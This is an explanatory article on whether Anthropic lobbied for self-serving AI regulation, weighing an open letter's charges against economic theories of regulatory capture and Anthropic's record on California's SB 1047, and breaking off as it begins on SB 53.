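# Does Anthropic lobby for self-serving AI regulation? The MisAnthropic Statement's charge and the record

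## What does the MisAnthropic Statement accuse Anthropic of?

The MisAnthropic Statement is a three-sentence open letter against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the letter and put it online on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories make four accusations and conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The last accusation is that Anthropic has "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

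Researchers who had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers, including his sister Daniela, eventually joined him, according to a company profile by Contrary Research. The founders set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation. Its directors owe shareholders a duty to seek profit, but the law also lets them put the company's stated mission first, which is to see that "transformative AI helps people and society flourish". On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in an initial public offering (IPO). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, an issue of CAIS's newsletter, put the money raised at more than $81 billion and the company's value at $1.5 trillion, and call it the largest IPO ever. Critics expect the listing to test Anthropic's promise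 to put safety ahead of commercial success, as McQue (2026) reported for the American public broadcaster NPR in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*

CAIS does research and advocacy on the dangers of advanced AI. Many people first heard of it in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence warning that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed that warning, so he and Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, agree that the technology could be catastrophic. They disagree about what a company whose leaders believe this should do, and part of that disagreement is about law.

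American lawmakers aim most AI safety rules at the *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Because courts need a test they can apply, legislators usually define these companies by computing power and annual revenue. California's SB 53, a safety law that Anthropic endorsed, covers companies with revenues above $500 million whose models take massive computing power to train, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. The statute sets the computing threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. Such thresholds cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not a university group or a young start-up.

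*Federal preemption* occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, as it did with the minimum wage, or a ceiling, which forbids stricter rules. In 1978, for instance, Congress barred states from regulating air fares. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that a campaign in Washington to preempt state AI laws had revived by late 2025.

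Preemption can make the phrase "lobbied for regulation" misleading. Suppose a company asks Congress for a mild federal safety law that bars states from setting stricter rules. The company can truthfully say it lobbied for regulation. But if the law passes, any stricter state laws will no longer apply, and the company may well have fewer obligations than before.

### The four charges

The first charge concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic has warned that such systems could concentrate power and escape human control. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that, despite this warning, the company "races to build it first". In its announcement, CAIS says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to stock-market investors as a core advantage, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), an article on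 the technology site The Next Web.

The signatories next accuse Anthropic of using what they call "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. According to the letter's preamble, they single out Anthropic from several companies in the same race because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends.

The word "political" connects the branding to the lobbying. A legislator who sees Anthropic as the responsible company will probably give its advice on a safety bill more weight than the same advice from a firm without that reputation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, says Anthropic has long counted on this. Hashim describes a plan in which Anthropic gains influence in Washington through a leading position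 in AI, then uses that influence to argue for policy adequate to catastrophic risks. If Anthropic used it to argue for policy that suits itself, its reputation would make the damage worse.

The third charge is that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". This refers at least to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's unilateral commitments to pause, which had applied whatever its competitors did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the change at the time as the removal of a core safety commitment. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, had long thought the policy focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on the everyday failures of chatbots. She saw a commercial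 motive for the change, and in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* she called it "a strategic announcement to show that they’re open for business". Her description supports the charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but not that it did so quietly, since she calls the change an announcement. The change also makes the fourth charge more important. Now that Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone, a law that makes every company pause matters more as a safeguard, and so does what Anthropic tells lawmakers.

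### What stands behind the lobbying charge

The letter gives no evidence for its claim that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation". It names no bill, legislature or date. The letter is only three sentences long, but the rest of the web page (the preamble, the signatories, a form for new signatures and contact addresses) gives no example either.

According to Constantin, CAIS's announcement accuses Anthropic of having lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. This charge is more definite than the letter's, and somewhat different. A company that lobbies for self-serving regulation wants rules that suit it, while one that lobbies to weaken safety bills wants to be left alone. A mild federal law with a ceiling on regulation would fit both descriptions, but in general the two charges need different proof. To show that Anthropic lobbied for self-serving regulation, a critic has to show that a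 rule it asked for benefits it, perhaps by burdening its competitors more. To show that Anthropic lobbied to weaken a bill, a critic only has to find the request and compare the bill before and after. Calling that result self-serving would also require ruling out that Anthropic thought the cut provisions were bad policy.

One episode closely fits CAIS's version. On 16 October 2026, a month before the letter appeared, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judged that the draft read like the company's business interests "winning out over its purported safety concerns". "Quietly" describes this episode better than it describes the February policy change, because the public learned of the draft from a leak.

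Older complaints make similar charges. A long post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who worry about AI risk, argues that Anthropic systematically tried to weaken or kill strong safety measures. The post, whose title begins *What could be more topical on the EAF*, covers Anthropic's lobbying on European Union rules, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. CAIS was a party to the fight over SB 1047, which its political arm co-sponsored.

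At least one newspaper took the complaint in CAIS's sense from the start, as a charge that Anthropic asks for too little regulation. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026), published in The National on the day the letter appeared, carried a summary line about critics who say that Anthropic has retreated on its promises about regulation. Several people who signed the letter would be surprised to have that complaint attributed to them.

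### Who signed, and what they want from regulation

The clearest case is Guillaume Verdon, who under the name Beff Jezos founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose members want AI built as fast as possible. George Hotz, who founded the driving-software company comma.ai and the AI hardware firm the tiny corp, has also argued for years against putting AI under central control. Neither has any evident reason to mind if Anthropic weakens a safety bill. People who share their outlook usually criticize Anthropic for wanting safety bills at all.

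Thomas Wolf has a more specific interest. He co-founded Hugging Face, a platform where developers share *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A rule that holds developers responsible for what strangers later do with their models is a heavy burden for people who give models away and a lighter one for Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models on its own systems and sells access to them. The heads of an open-source investment fund and of two foundations for open technology also signed.

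The people at the other end want frontier development to stop. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligent AI for longer than Anthropic has existed. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, and Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The day after the letter, Soares published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* under his screen name (So8res, 2026). It responds to AI executives' common defence that they cannot stop the race and can at least run it more safely than the others. Soares says he does not know whether that is a good enough reason to build something that threatens everyone's life, but he argues that anyone who accepts it has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make the race seem unavoidable. By that standard, a company fails if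 it asks Congress for a modest law when it could have asked for a strong one, even if the modest law does not increase its profits.

Two of the best-known academic signatories are harder to place on this scale. Oliver Hart won the Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, has long written about money's influence on legislatures. Those subjects bear more on whether a company keeps its promises and how it influences lawmakers than on how fast anyone should build AI. Many other signatories come from fields even further from that question, including three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the head of the Authors Guild, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal.

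Hendrycks presents this variety as the letter's strength. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," he said in a statement that Constantin quotes, but they all recognise the danger. The variety does lend support to the claim that Anthropic is racing towards something it calls dangerous, because an accelerationist and a pause campaigner can look at the same facts and agree that the company's words and conduct do not match. It lends much less support to the charge about lobbying. If Anthropic lobbied for a bill that required government permission before a company trains a larger model, Verdon could call the lobbying self-serving, arguing that a rich incumbent can get permission and a newcomer cannot. If Anthropic lobbied against the same bill, Elmore could also call that self-serving. The phrase "self-serving regulation" is vague enough for both to sign while objecting to opposite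 conduct, so their signatures do not corroborate the same fact.

Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* on the Swiss news site watson, reported that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 by 24 November. Anyone can sign through a web form that requires a name, an email address and confirmation by email. Title and affiliation are optional, and the page displays around 90 names with their titles. The count of more than 1,000 measures public support, which grew quickly in the week of the IPO, and has little to do with how many people have studied Anthropic's dealings with lawmakers.

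### The organisers, Anthropic's defence and the question of motive

On the day the letter came out, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks described the letter as led by CAIS. The second account is better supported, since both contact addresses on the letter's page belong to CAIS.

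Some of the people making the charge have ties to Anthropic's competitors. Igor Babuschkin, one of the first names on the page, co-founded xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and now runs another firm, River AI. xAI announced Hendrycks as an adviser when it launched in July 2023. These ties are a reason to want documents behind the lobbying charge, but they do not make it false, and they cannot explain why a Harvard economist or a pause campaigner would sign. The preamble describes Anthropic "and its rivals" as racing to build superintelligence, although the three sentences that people endorsed name only Anthropic.

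Two months earlier, in September, Anthropic had defended itself against a similar attack from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson answered that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about both the benefits and the risks of AI, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which by then no longer contained the promise to pause alone. This defence responds to the charge about branding and partly to the charge about pledges, but strong safeguards on a model are not evidence either way about what a company asks of Congress.

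Hendrycks's criticism allows that Anthropic could lobby for its own advantage with a clear conscience, because its leaders would see the company's success and the public interest as the same thing. The letter ends with a call to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good", and when it came out he warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". He had raised a related theme two months earlier in *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026), which attacked utilitarians at AI companies (people who judge an action by the total well-being it produces). He wrote that they imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about.

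The best-known recent defence of the AI companies against charges of this kind is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) published a month before the letter. He rejects as clearly false the theories that companies talk about catastrophe to sell their products, to distract from present harms, or to get regulators to shut out smaller competitors. He argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, that the executives were giving the same warnings before they had companies to enrich, and that this would be an incredibly dumb plot. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks the warnings are fake, but the letter's first sentence relies on the warnings and complains that Anthropic does not act on them. Amodei could have believed everything he said about the danger since before Anthropic existed, and his company could still have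 asked a legislature to remove the clause that would have cost it the most.

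## What would make a company's lobbying self-serving?

Lobbying is self-serving in the everyday sense when a company asks for a rule because the company would benefit from it. Economists have studied such requests for more than fifty years, mostly by asking who gains and who loses from the rule rather than what the company believes.

### Why a business might want regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Many economists had assumed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it.

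Stigler listed four favours that an industry might want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers want less margarine) and fixed prices. Established firms usually gain more from control over entry than from a subsidy, which they have to share with every newcomer it attracts. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk line since Congress created it in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

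In Stigler's account, voters put up with this because learning about a rule takes more effort than its cost to them justifies. He estimated that quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. Spread over the whole country, that gave no household much reason to study the quotas, while the refiners had a strong reason to.

Economists now call it *regulatory capture* when regulation is shaped to serve the regulated industry, or one firm in it, more than the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase. According to a retrospective in ProMarket, he overclaimed in his most famous line, about industries acquiring regulation. Stigler admitted exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought them rare. His theory is a good reason to check who gains from a rule, but not to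 assume the answer.

Capture can happen without bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. In AI, it could happen simply because officials need help. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), lawmakers who know how little they understand turn to people who do, many of whom work for the dominant companies.

Scholars disagree about how much a critic has to prove to show regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) require both a policy that goes against the public interest and industry influence that brought it about. By that definition, lobbying for a bill that never passes isn't capture. The MisAnthropic Statement accuses Anthropic only of having lobbied for self-serving regulation, so the charge could be true even if all of that lobbying failed.

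Stigler wrote mostly about whole industries, but a single firm can also use regulation against its competitors. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with selling at a loss until rivals go bankrupt. Selling at a loss is expensive, and the payoff is distant and uncertain. Raising a rival's costs can pay at once, even if the rival stays in business, because a rival with higher costs produces less and the market price goes up. It can also cost the dominant firm almost nothing, as in the paper's example of a mandatory product standard that can exclude rivals.

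The strategy can be profitable even when the rule raises the costs of the firm that wanted it. Suppose a rule adds $3 to the cost of each unit that small rivals make and $1 to the large firm's, and the market price rises by $2. The large firm then earns $1 more per unit. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the strategy is profitable when the rule raises the price the firm can charge at its current output by more than it raises the firm's average cost. This is easier when customers are less willing to go without the product.

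The model has one dominant firm and many small ones, which only partly resembles frontier AI. A rule that costs Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about the same gives none of them an edge over the other two. Any edge it gives them is over smaller companies or companies with a different business, such as those that release open-weight models.

In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review proposed regulations. He expected industry to welcome his attempts to get rid of expensive ones, but some of the industry representatives he met were afraid he would succeed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they oppose drinking, and bootleggers support them because they get the Sunday customers to themselves. The Baptists give legislators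 a moral argument and the bootleggers make money, without anyone having to conspire or even lie. Alexander's objection that a regulatory plot by AI companies would be incredibly dumb therefore doesn't apply to this theory.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later called the idea "perhaps novel but crude". It is crude in treating bootleggers and Baptists as different people, whereas a company that warns of catastrophe and also sells AI may be both. A legislator therefore learns little from knowing who is speaking and more from the details of the bill, which can affect the two interests differently. For example, a clause that funds police raids on illegal stills could ruin a bootlegger but wouldn't harm a Baptist.

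### Four ways a rule can serve the firm that asks for it

A rule can burden the firm's rivals more than the firm itself, or make the firm's existing practice the legal standard. A weak rule can block stronger ones. A rule can also shield the firm from something the government might otherwise do to it.

A company can use regulation to burden its rivals only if the rule is strict, since a law that requires nothing raises nobody's costs. People usually mean this tactic when they accuse an AI company of regulatory capture, and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of it in 2025.

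Making one's existing practice the legal standard is an old method. Yandle traces it to the London weavers of the thirteenth century, who got a provision into Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the realm to have the same dimensions as theirs, so they had nothing to change. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large technology companies may want a law that repeats what they already do, so that they avoid new spending on compliance while their competitors have to catch up. Such a law is less demanding for companies that already do what it requires. A duty to publish a safety policy, for example, hardly affects a company that already publishes one.

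A weak rule serves a firm when it replaces a stronger one. Federal preemption is the obvious way to do this, and other AI companies have openly asked for it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Google's call for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI's proposal for a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" with the federal government. A critic judging such a request has to compare the proposal with the state laws it would override and with those that states would probably have passed later. The second comparison is harder and leaves more room for argument.

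A weak rule can be worse than none. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts the system for a particular use. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety, and the builder chooses how much safety and performance to put in before passing the system to the specialist. A weak standard imposed on the specialist alone could backfire. The model is a simplified game, but the result is a reason to look closely at any company's proposal that puts the duties on others.

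Shielding also relies on a lenient rule, though the rule may look like a grant of power. For example, a law might let a federal agency order a dangerous model off the market, but only once the model threatens to kill 1,000 people. That number is a *risk threshold*, the size of harm at which a legal duty or power applies. The law adds to the government's power if the agency had no such power before, but if it replaces laws that already let officials act against smaller dangers, it protects the developer in every case below 1,000 deaths. A clause that bars lawsuits against any company that follows its own published safety plan would work similarly.

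A single bill could impose costs on smaller competitors, copy the sponsor's own policies and forbid states to go further. But showing that a bill is too weak does not support the claim that it would crush start-ups, and probably undermines that claim.

### What a $10 million rule does to large and small firms

Suppose a safety law costs every company $10 million a year, whatever its size, because each has to pay testers, lawyers and people to write reports. That is about 0.03% of revenue for a leading AI developer with annual revenue of $33.2 billion, 2% for a company with $500 million, and 50% for a start-up with $20 million, which could be forced to close.

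This is a fixed cost, meaning it does not grow with sales, and it works a little differently from the $3 and $1 in the earlier example. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, which make each additional sale more expensive. A fixed cost gives a rival that can afford it no reason to sell less. It does damage when a rival cannot afford it and leaves the market or never enters.

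If the legislature exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the line California drew in SB 53, the start-up's burden falls from 50% of its revenue to zero. The heaviest remaining burden is the 2% that a company just above the line pays, about 66 times the share the giant pays. That could still annoy a mid-sized challenger, and a company approaching the line has some reason to dislike it, but the law no longer shuts out newcomers. Anyone who says that such a law protects large developers from start-ups has to find some other cost that start-ups bear, perhaps one passed on by the developer of a large model they build on.

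A legislature may well exempt small firms from a bill because there are many of them and they complain. The exemption therefore does not prove that a large company supporting the bill is generous, and it matters who asked for it. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8%.

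Revenue also understates what an AI start-up can pay, since many are funded by investors. An economist at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". $10 million is 1% of a billion-dollar training run. The economist's point holds for companies that want to build frontier models, which are the ones frontier safety laws cover, but not for a small firm that a badly drafted law covers by accident.

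### Why a benefit to the firm does not settle the matter

Some rules help both the public and large firms. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) recounts two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American drug companies have to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, and large companies can bear the expense far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which Congress passed to make banks safer, imposed costs that drove out many small banks. Both rules gave large firms an advantage, but that doesn't mean patients would be better off with untested drugs.

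Salop and Scheffman distinguish between whether a strategy is profitable to the dominant firm, whether it injures competitors, and whether it makes consumers worse off. A critic has to establish each of these separately. In their model, a rule that raises prices can still leave consumers better off if it makes the product worth more to them, and a safety standard might do that. In Laufer and colleagues' model, well-chosen standards on both the builder and the specialist produced more safety and better performance than no regulation, because each firm could count on the other to do its part.

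Motive is even harder to judge. A company that thinks AI could kill millions of people and a company that wants to embarrass a careless competitor might both ask for mandatory safety tests, in the same words. If the first company already runs such tests, the law will favour it because it acted early on its belief, and it would be strange to hold that against it. But sincerity doesn't show that a law is good, since sincere and greedy companies alike can ask for good or bad laws.

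People who accuse companies of capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture, which seem to serve the companies that make them. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a tactic in which industry alleges regulatory capture to defeat a rule it dislikes. An investor in start-ups who says a safety bill favors Anthropic may be right, but would probably denounce the bill even if it didn't.

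### What studies of AI lobbying have found

*Generative Influence*, a report by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists work on AI issues. There is much less research on what the lobbying achieves.

Wei and colleagues' study is the best guide to what informed people feared before most of the laws in this dispute existed. In January and February 2024 they conducted 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One was the economist who mentioned billion-dollar training runs. The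 other thought that AI developers were not seeking protection because they had not yet built a successful business from their products. That reason no longer holds, given what investors paid for Anthropic's shares in November 2026.

The interviewees named agenda-setting most often as a channel of influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews, followed by direct advocacy in 13. Agenda-setting includes promoting a company's own rules as the natural model for law, and one of the examples was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Wei and colleagues add that this is not always harmful, and most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. With 17 interviews, the study can show which worries were common among specialists, but not how often companies got the policies they wanted.

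*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of safety or ethics without doing much about either. It reports 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves and 75 from Reuters coverage between late 2023 and early 2025. The paper classes Anthropic as one of the "Big AI" companies.

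The number is less alarming than it sounds. Two researchers read each article independently, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the shared collection and 3% of those from Reuters, so the result depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list also counts lobbying as a mechanism of capture whatever the lobbyist wants, so lobbying for a strict safety law would add to the total.

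A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It tested whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, as the theory of information capture predicts. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the theory. They also repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching what one group wanted is not, by itself, evidence of capture.

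Trade associations complicate the result, because they often speak for the same businesses and cite more law and government material. Tran and colleagues suspect a division of labour. Companies also choose what to say in public comments, as they do in Senate hearings such as the six from 2023 and 2024 that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined for signs of industry influence. A draft bill that a company gives to a congressional office appears in neither place unless somebody leaks it.

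### Tests that Anthropic's record can pass or fail

Nobody can observe a company's motives directly, so it is fair to say in advance what would count for and against the charge. The economics suggests starting with who bears the cost. For each duty that Anthropic has requested, one can ask what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and smaller developers would each have to change, and who is exempt. If the duty changes nothing at Anthropic and a great deal at other companies, the request looks self-serving. If Anthropic would pay as much as its largest competitors and small firms would pay nothing, the claim that it is raising rivals' costs is doubtful.

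Another test compares what the company requests in private with what it supports in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a survey posted on LessWrong, reaches the same impression, though its author used only public information and could not check. Some differences are innocent, since a private draft may already contain the compromises a legislator needs to win votes. It would be damaging if the private text were weaker every time and the missing clauses were among those that would have cost Anthropic most.

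The company's reaction to stricter proposals is also informative, for the same reason as the clause about illegal stills. A developer that wants a law for the sake of safety should be willing to accept a tougher version, or at least not fight it. It may still have honest objections, since a tougher clause can be unworkable or can stop a bill that would otherwise pass. Such an objection is more believable when the company offers another way to reach the same goal than when its alternative simply removes the duty.

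Finally, when a company makes a choice that loses it money or political favour, that is some evidence that its motive isn't purely self-interest, because a purely self-interested company would avoid the loss. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the loss and on whether the company could expect to recover it. Spending $10 million on a campaign for safety laws is a small sacrifice for a company with revenue of $33.2 billion. Angering an administration that buys the company's products and can restrict their sale is a larger one. But Anthropic presents itself to customers and recruits as the responsible AI company, so a better reputation may make up for part of even a real sacrifice.

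## What has Anthropic asked of state legislatures?

American law on frontier AI safety has so far come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and Anthropic took a public position on each, and on an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Two of its letters about the vetoed bill are public in full, so anyone can compare what the company asked for with what the legislature did.

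### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. Its sponsors were CAIS's political arm, the youth-led group Encode Justice and the campaign group Economic Security California Action. The bill covered AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or help cause a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and could not release it if that risk was unreasonable.

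According to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a first offence could cost a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and a repeat offence up to 30%. If that computing cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million. Under early versions of the bill, the state could also sue over poor precautions before anyone was harmed, and a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance on precautions.

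Anthropic objected most to this power to act in advance, which it called pre-harm enforcement. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July 2024 that it did not support the bill in its current form. It promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes it requested, and said it might or might not do so if the legislature made only some of them.

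The main change was to replace enforcement before a catastrophe with liability after one. Every developer of a covered model would publish a protocol but decide for itself what went into it. The state could step in before a catastrophe only if a developer had failed to write, publish or carry out a protocol, had lied about it, or was about to cause a catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer with a bad protocol could share the blame even if a terrorist had misused its model. Anthropic admitted that nobody would hold a laptop manufacturer responsible in that way, but argued that developers can train an AI model to refuse to help with an attack.

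The letter also made many smaller requests. Anthropic wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division and to drop both a rule on uniform pricing for computing and AI models and a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who buy large amounts of computing power. It wanted 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours, no whistleblower protection for contractors' staff, and no mention of perjury or criminal penalties. Where the bill allowed the state to have a dangerous model deleted, Anthropic proposed locking away a minimal number of copies instead.

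Several of these changes would have been good for Anthropic. It sells access to AI models, so a rule on how to price them would have bound it, and every developer would rather have 15 days than three. Anthropic's reason for the main change was that AI safety was too young a science for a state agency to know which precautions work. It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which was less than a year old, and said the first attempt to apply it to a product had uncovered many ambiguities. That is a serious argument, and Anthropic proposed liability as another way to reach the same goal instead of simply removing the duty. But liability comes too late for the people a catastrophe kills, and a company may be unable to pay for the damage if the catastrophe is large enough.

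Nothing in the July letter would have raised costs for smaller competitors. Anthropic asked that the law allow its thresholds to be raised over time, so that it would cover fewer models. It also asked to exempt companies that adapted someone else's model from the full duties unless they spent at least $10 million on the work. The letter does fit CAIS's version of the charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills.

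The legislature gave Anthropic about half of what it asked for. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, quoted Wiener as saying that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed Anthropic's core concerns. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before a disaster. But a new Board of Frontier Models inside the state's Government Operations Agency took over some of the division's work. Developers still had to hire outside auditors, and the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a developer before any harm occurred. The bill also kept the cloud rule, the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower protections.

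On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the amended bill. Anthropic (2024) judged in the letter that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It called the burden feasible for companies like itself and noted that the bill largely exempted smaller ones. It remained uneasy about the audits because auditors would have to decide whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", a vague standard.

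Critics and Amodei now describe these events very differently. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, an article in the newsletter Hard Reset, writes that Anthropic "publicly opposed" SB 1047. In a post on X in December 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic sought a compromise that could become law and then sent a letter of cautious support. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, includes a full Chinese translation of the post.

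Lansing's "opposed" and Amodei's "support" are each half right. "Opposed" is a fair word for Anthropic's position in July, when it refused to support the bill and set conditions for changing its mind. But Lansing's account omits the August letter, in which Anthropic told Governor Newsom, who could veto the bill, that it would probably do more good than harm, which an opponent would not have written. "Support" is generous, because Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill in that letter and spent a good part of it on what was still wrong with the bill. He says he also phoned Newsom to repeat the company's position, which by then was closer to mild approval than to an endorsement.

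Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it, and the San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered their opposition. Members of Congress from Newsom's own party also opposed it. In a letter of 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still found "substantial problems" in how the bill worked. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

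Amodei's explanation is that SB 1047 could never have become law in its original form. He says the large AI companies, among which he did not count Anthropic with its roughly 500 employees, loathed the bill, and Newsom was almost certain to veto it unless at least one of them became neutral. He says he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, wrote most of the July letter himself, and nearly persuaded the industry to soften its opposition. He also says that an investor, whom he does not name, made mafia-style threats to get the company to oppose the bill outright. He read public choice economics, the field to which Stigler's theory belongs, to check the complaints about regulatory capture. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics apply the idea to AI in a way that makes hardly any sense.

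He may be right about the politics, but the veto does not prove it, because Newsom rejected the compromise too. Newsom's stated objection was that the bill targeted only the largest models. Anthropic's amendments would not have addressed this, since the company wanted the law to cover fewer models over time. The veto could equally suggest that the concessions achieved nothing and the sponsors might as well have kept the stronger text. The letters do show that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, Google and Meta, ended up leaning towards a bill with mandatory audits and fines in the hundreds of millions.

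### SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action returned as sponsors, and a nonprofit called the Secure AI Project replaced CAIS's political arm. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

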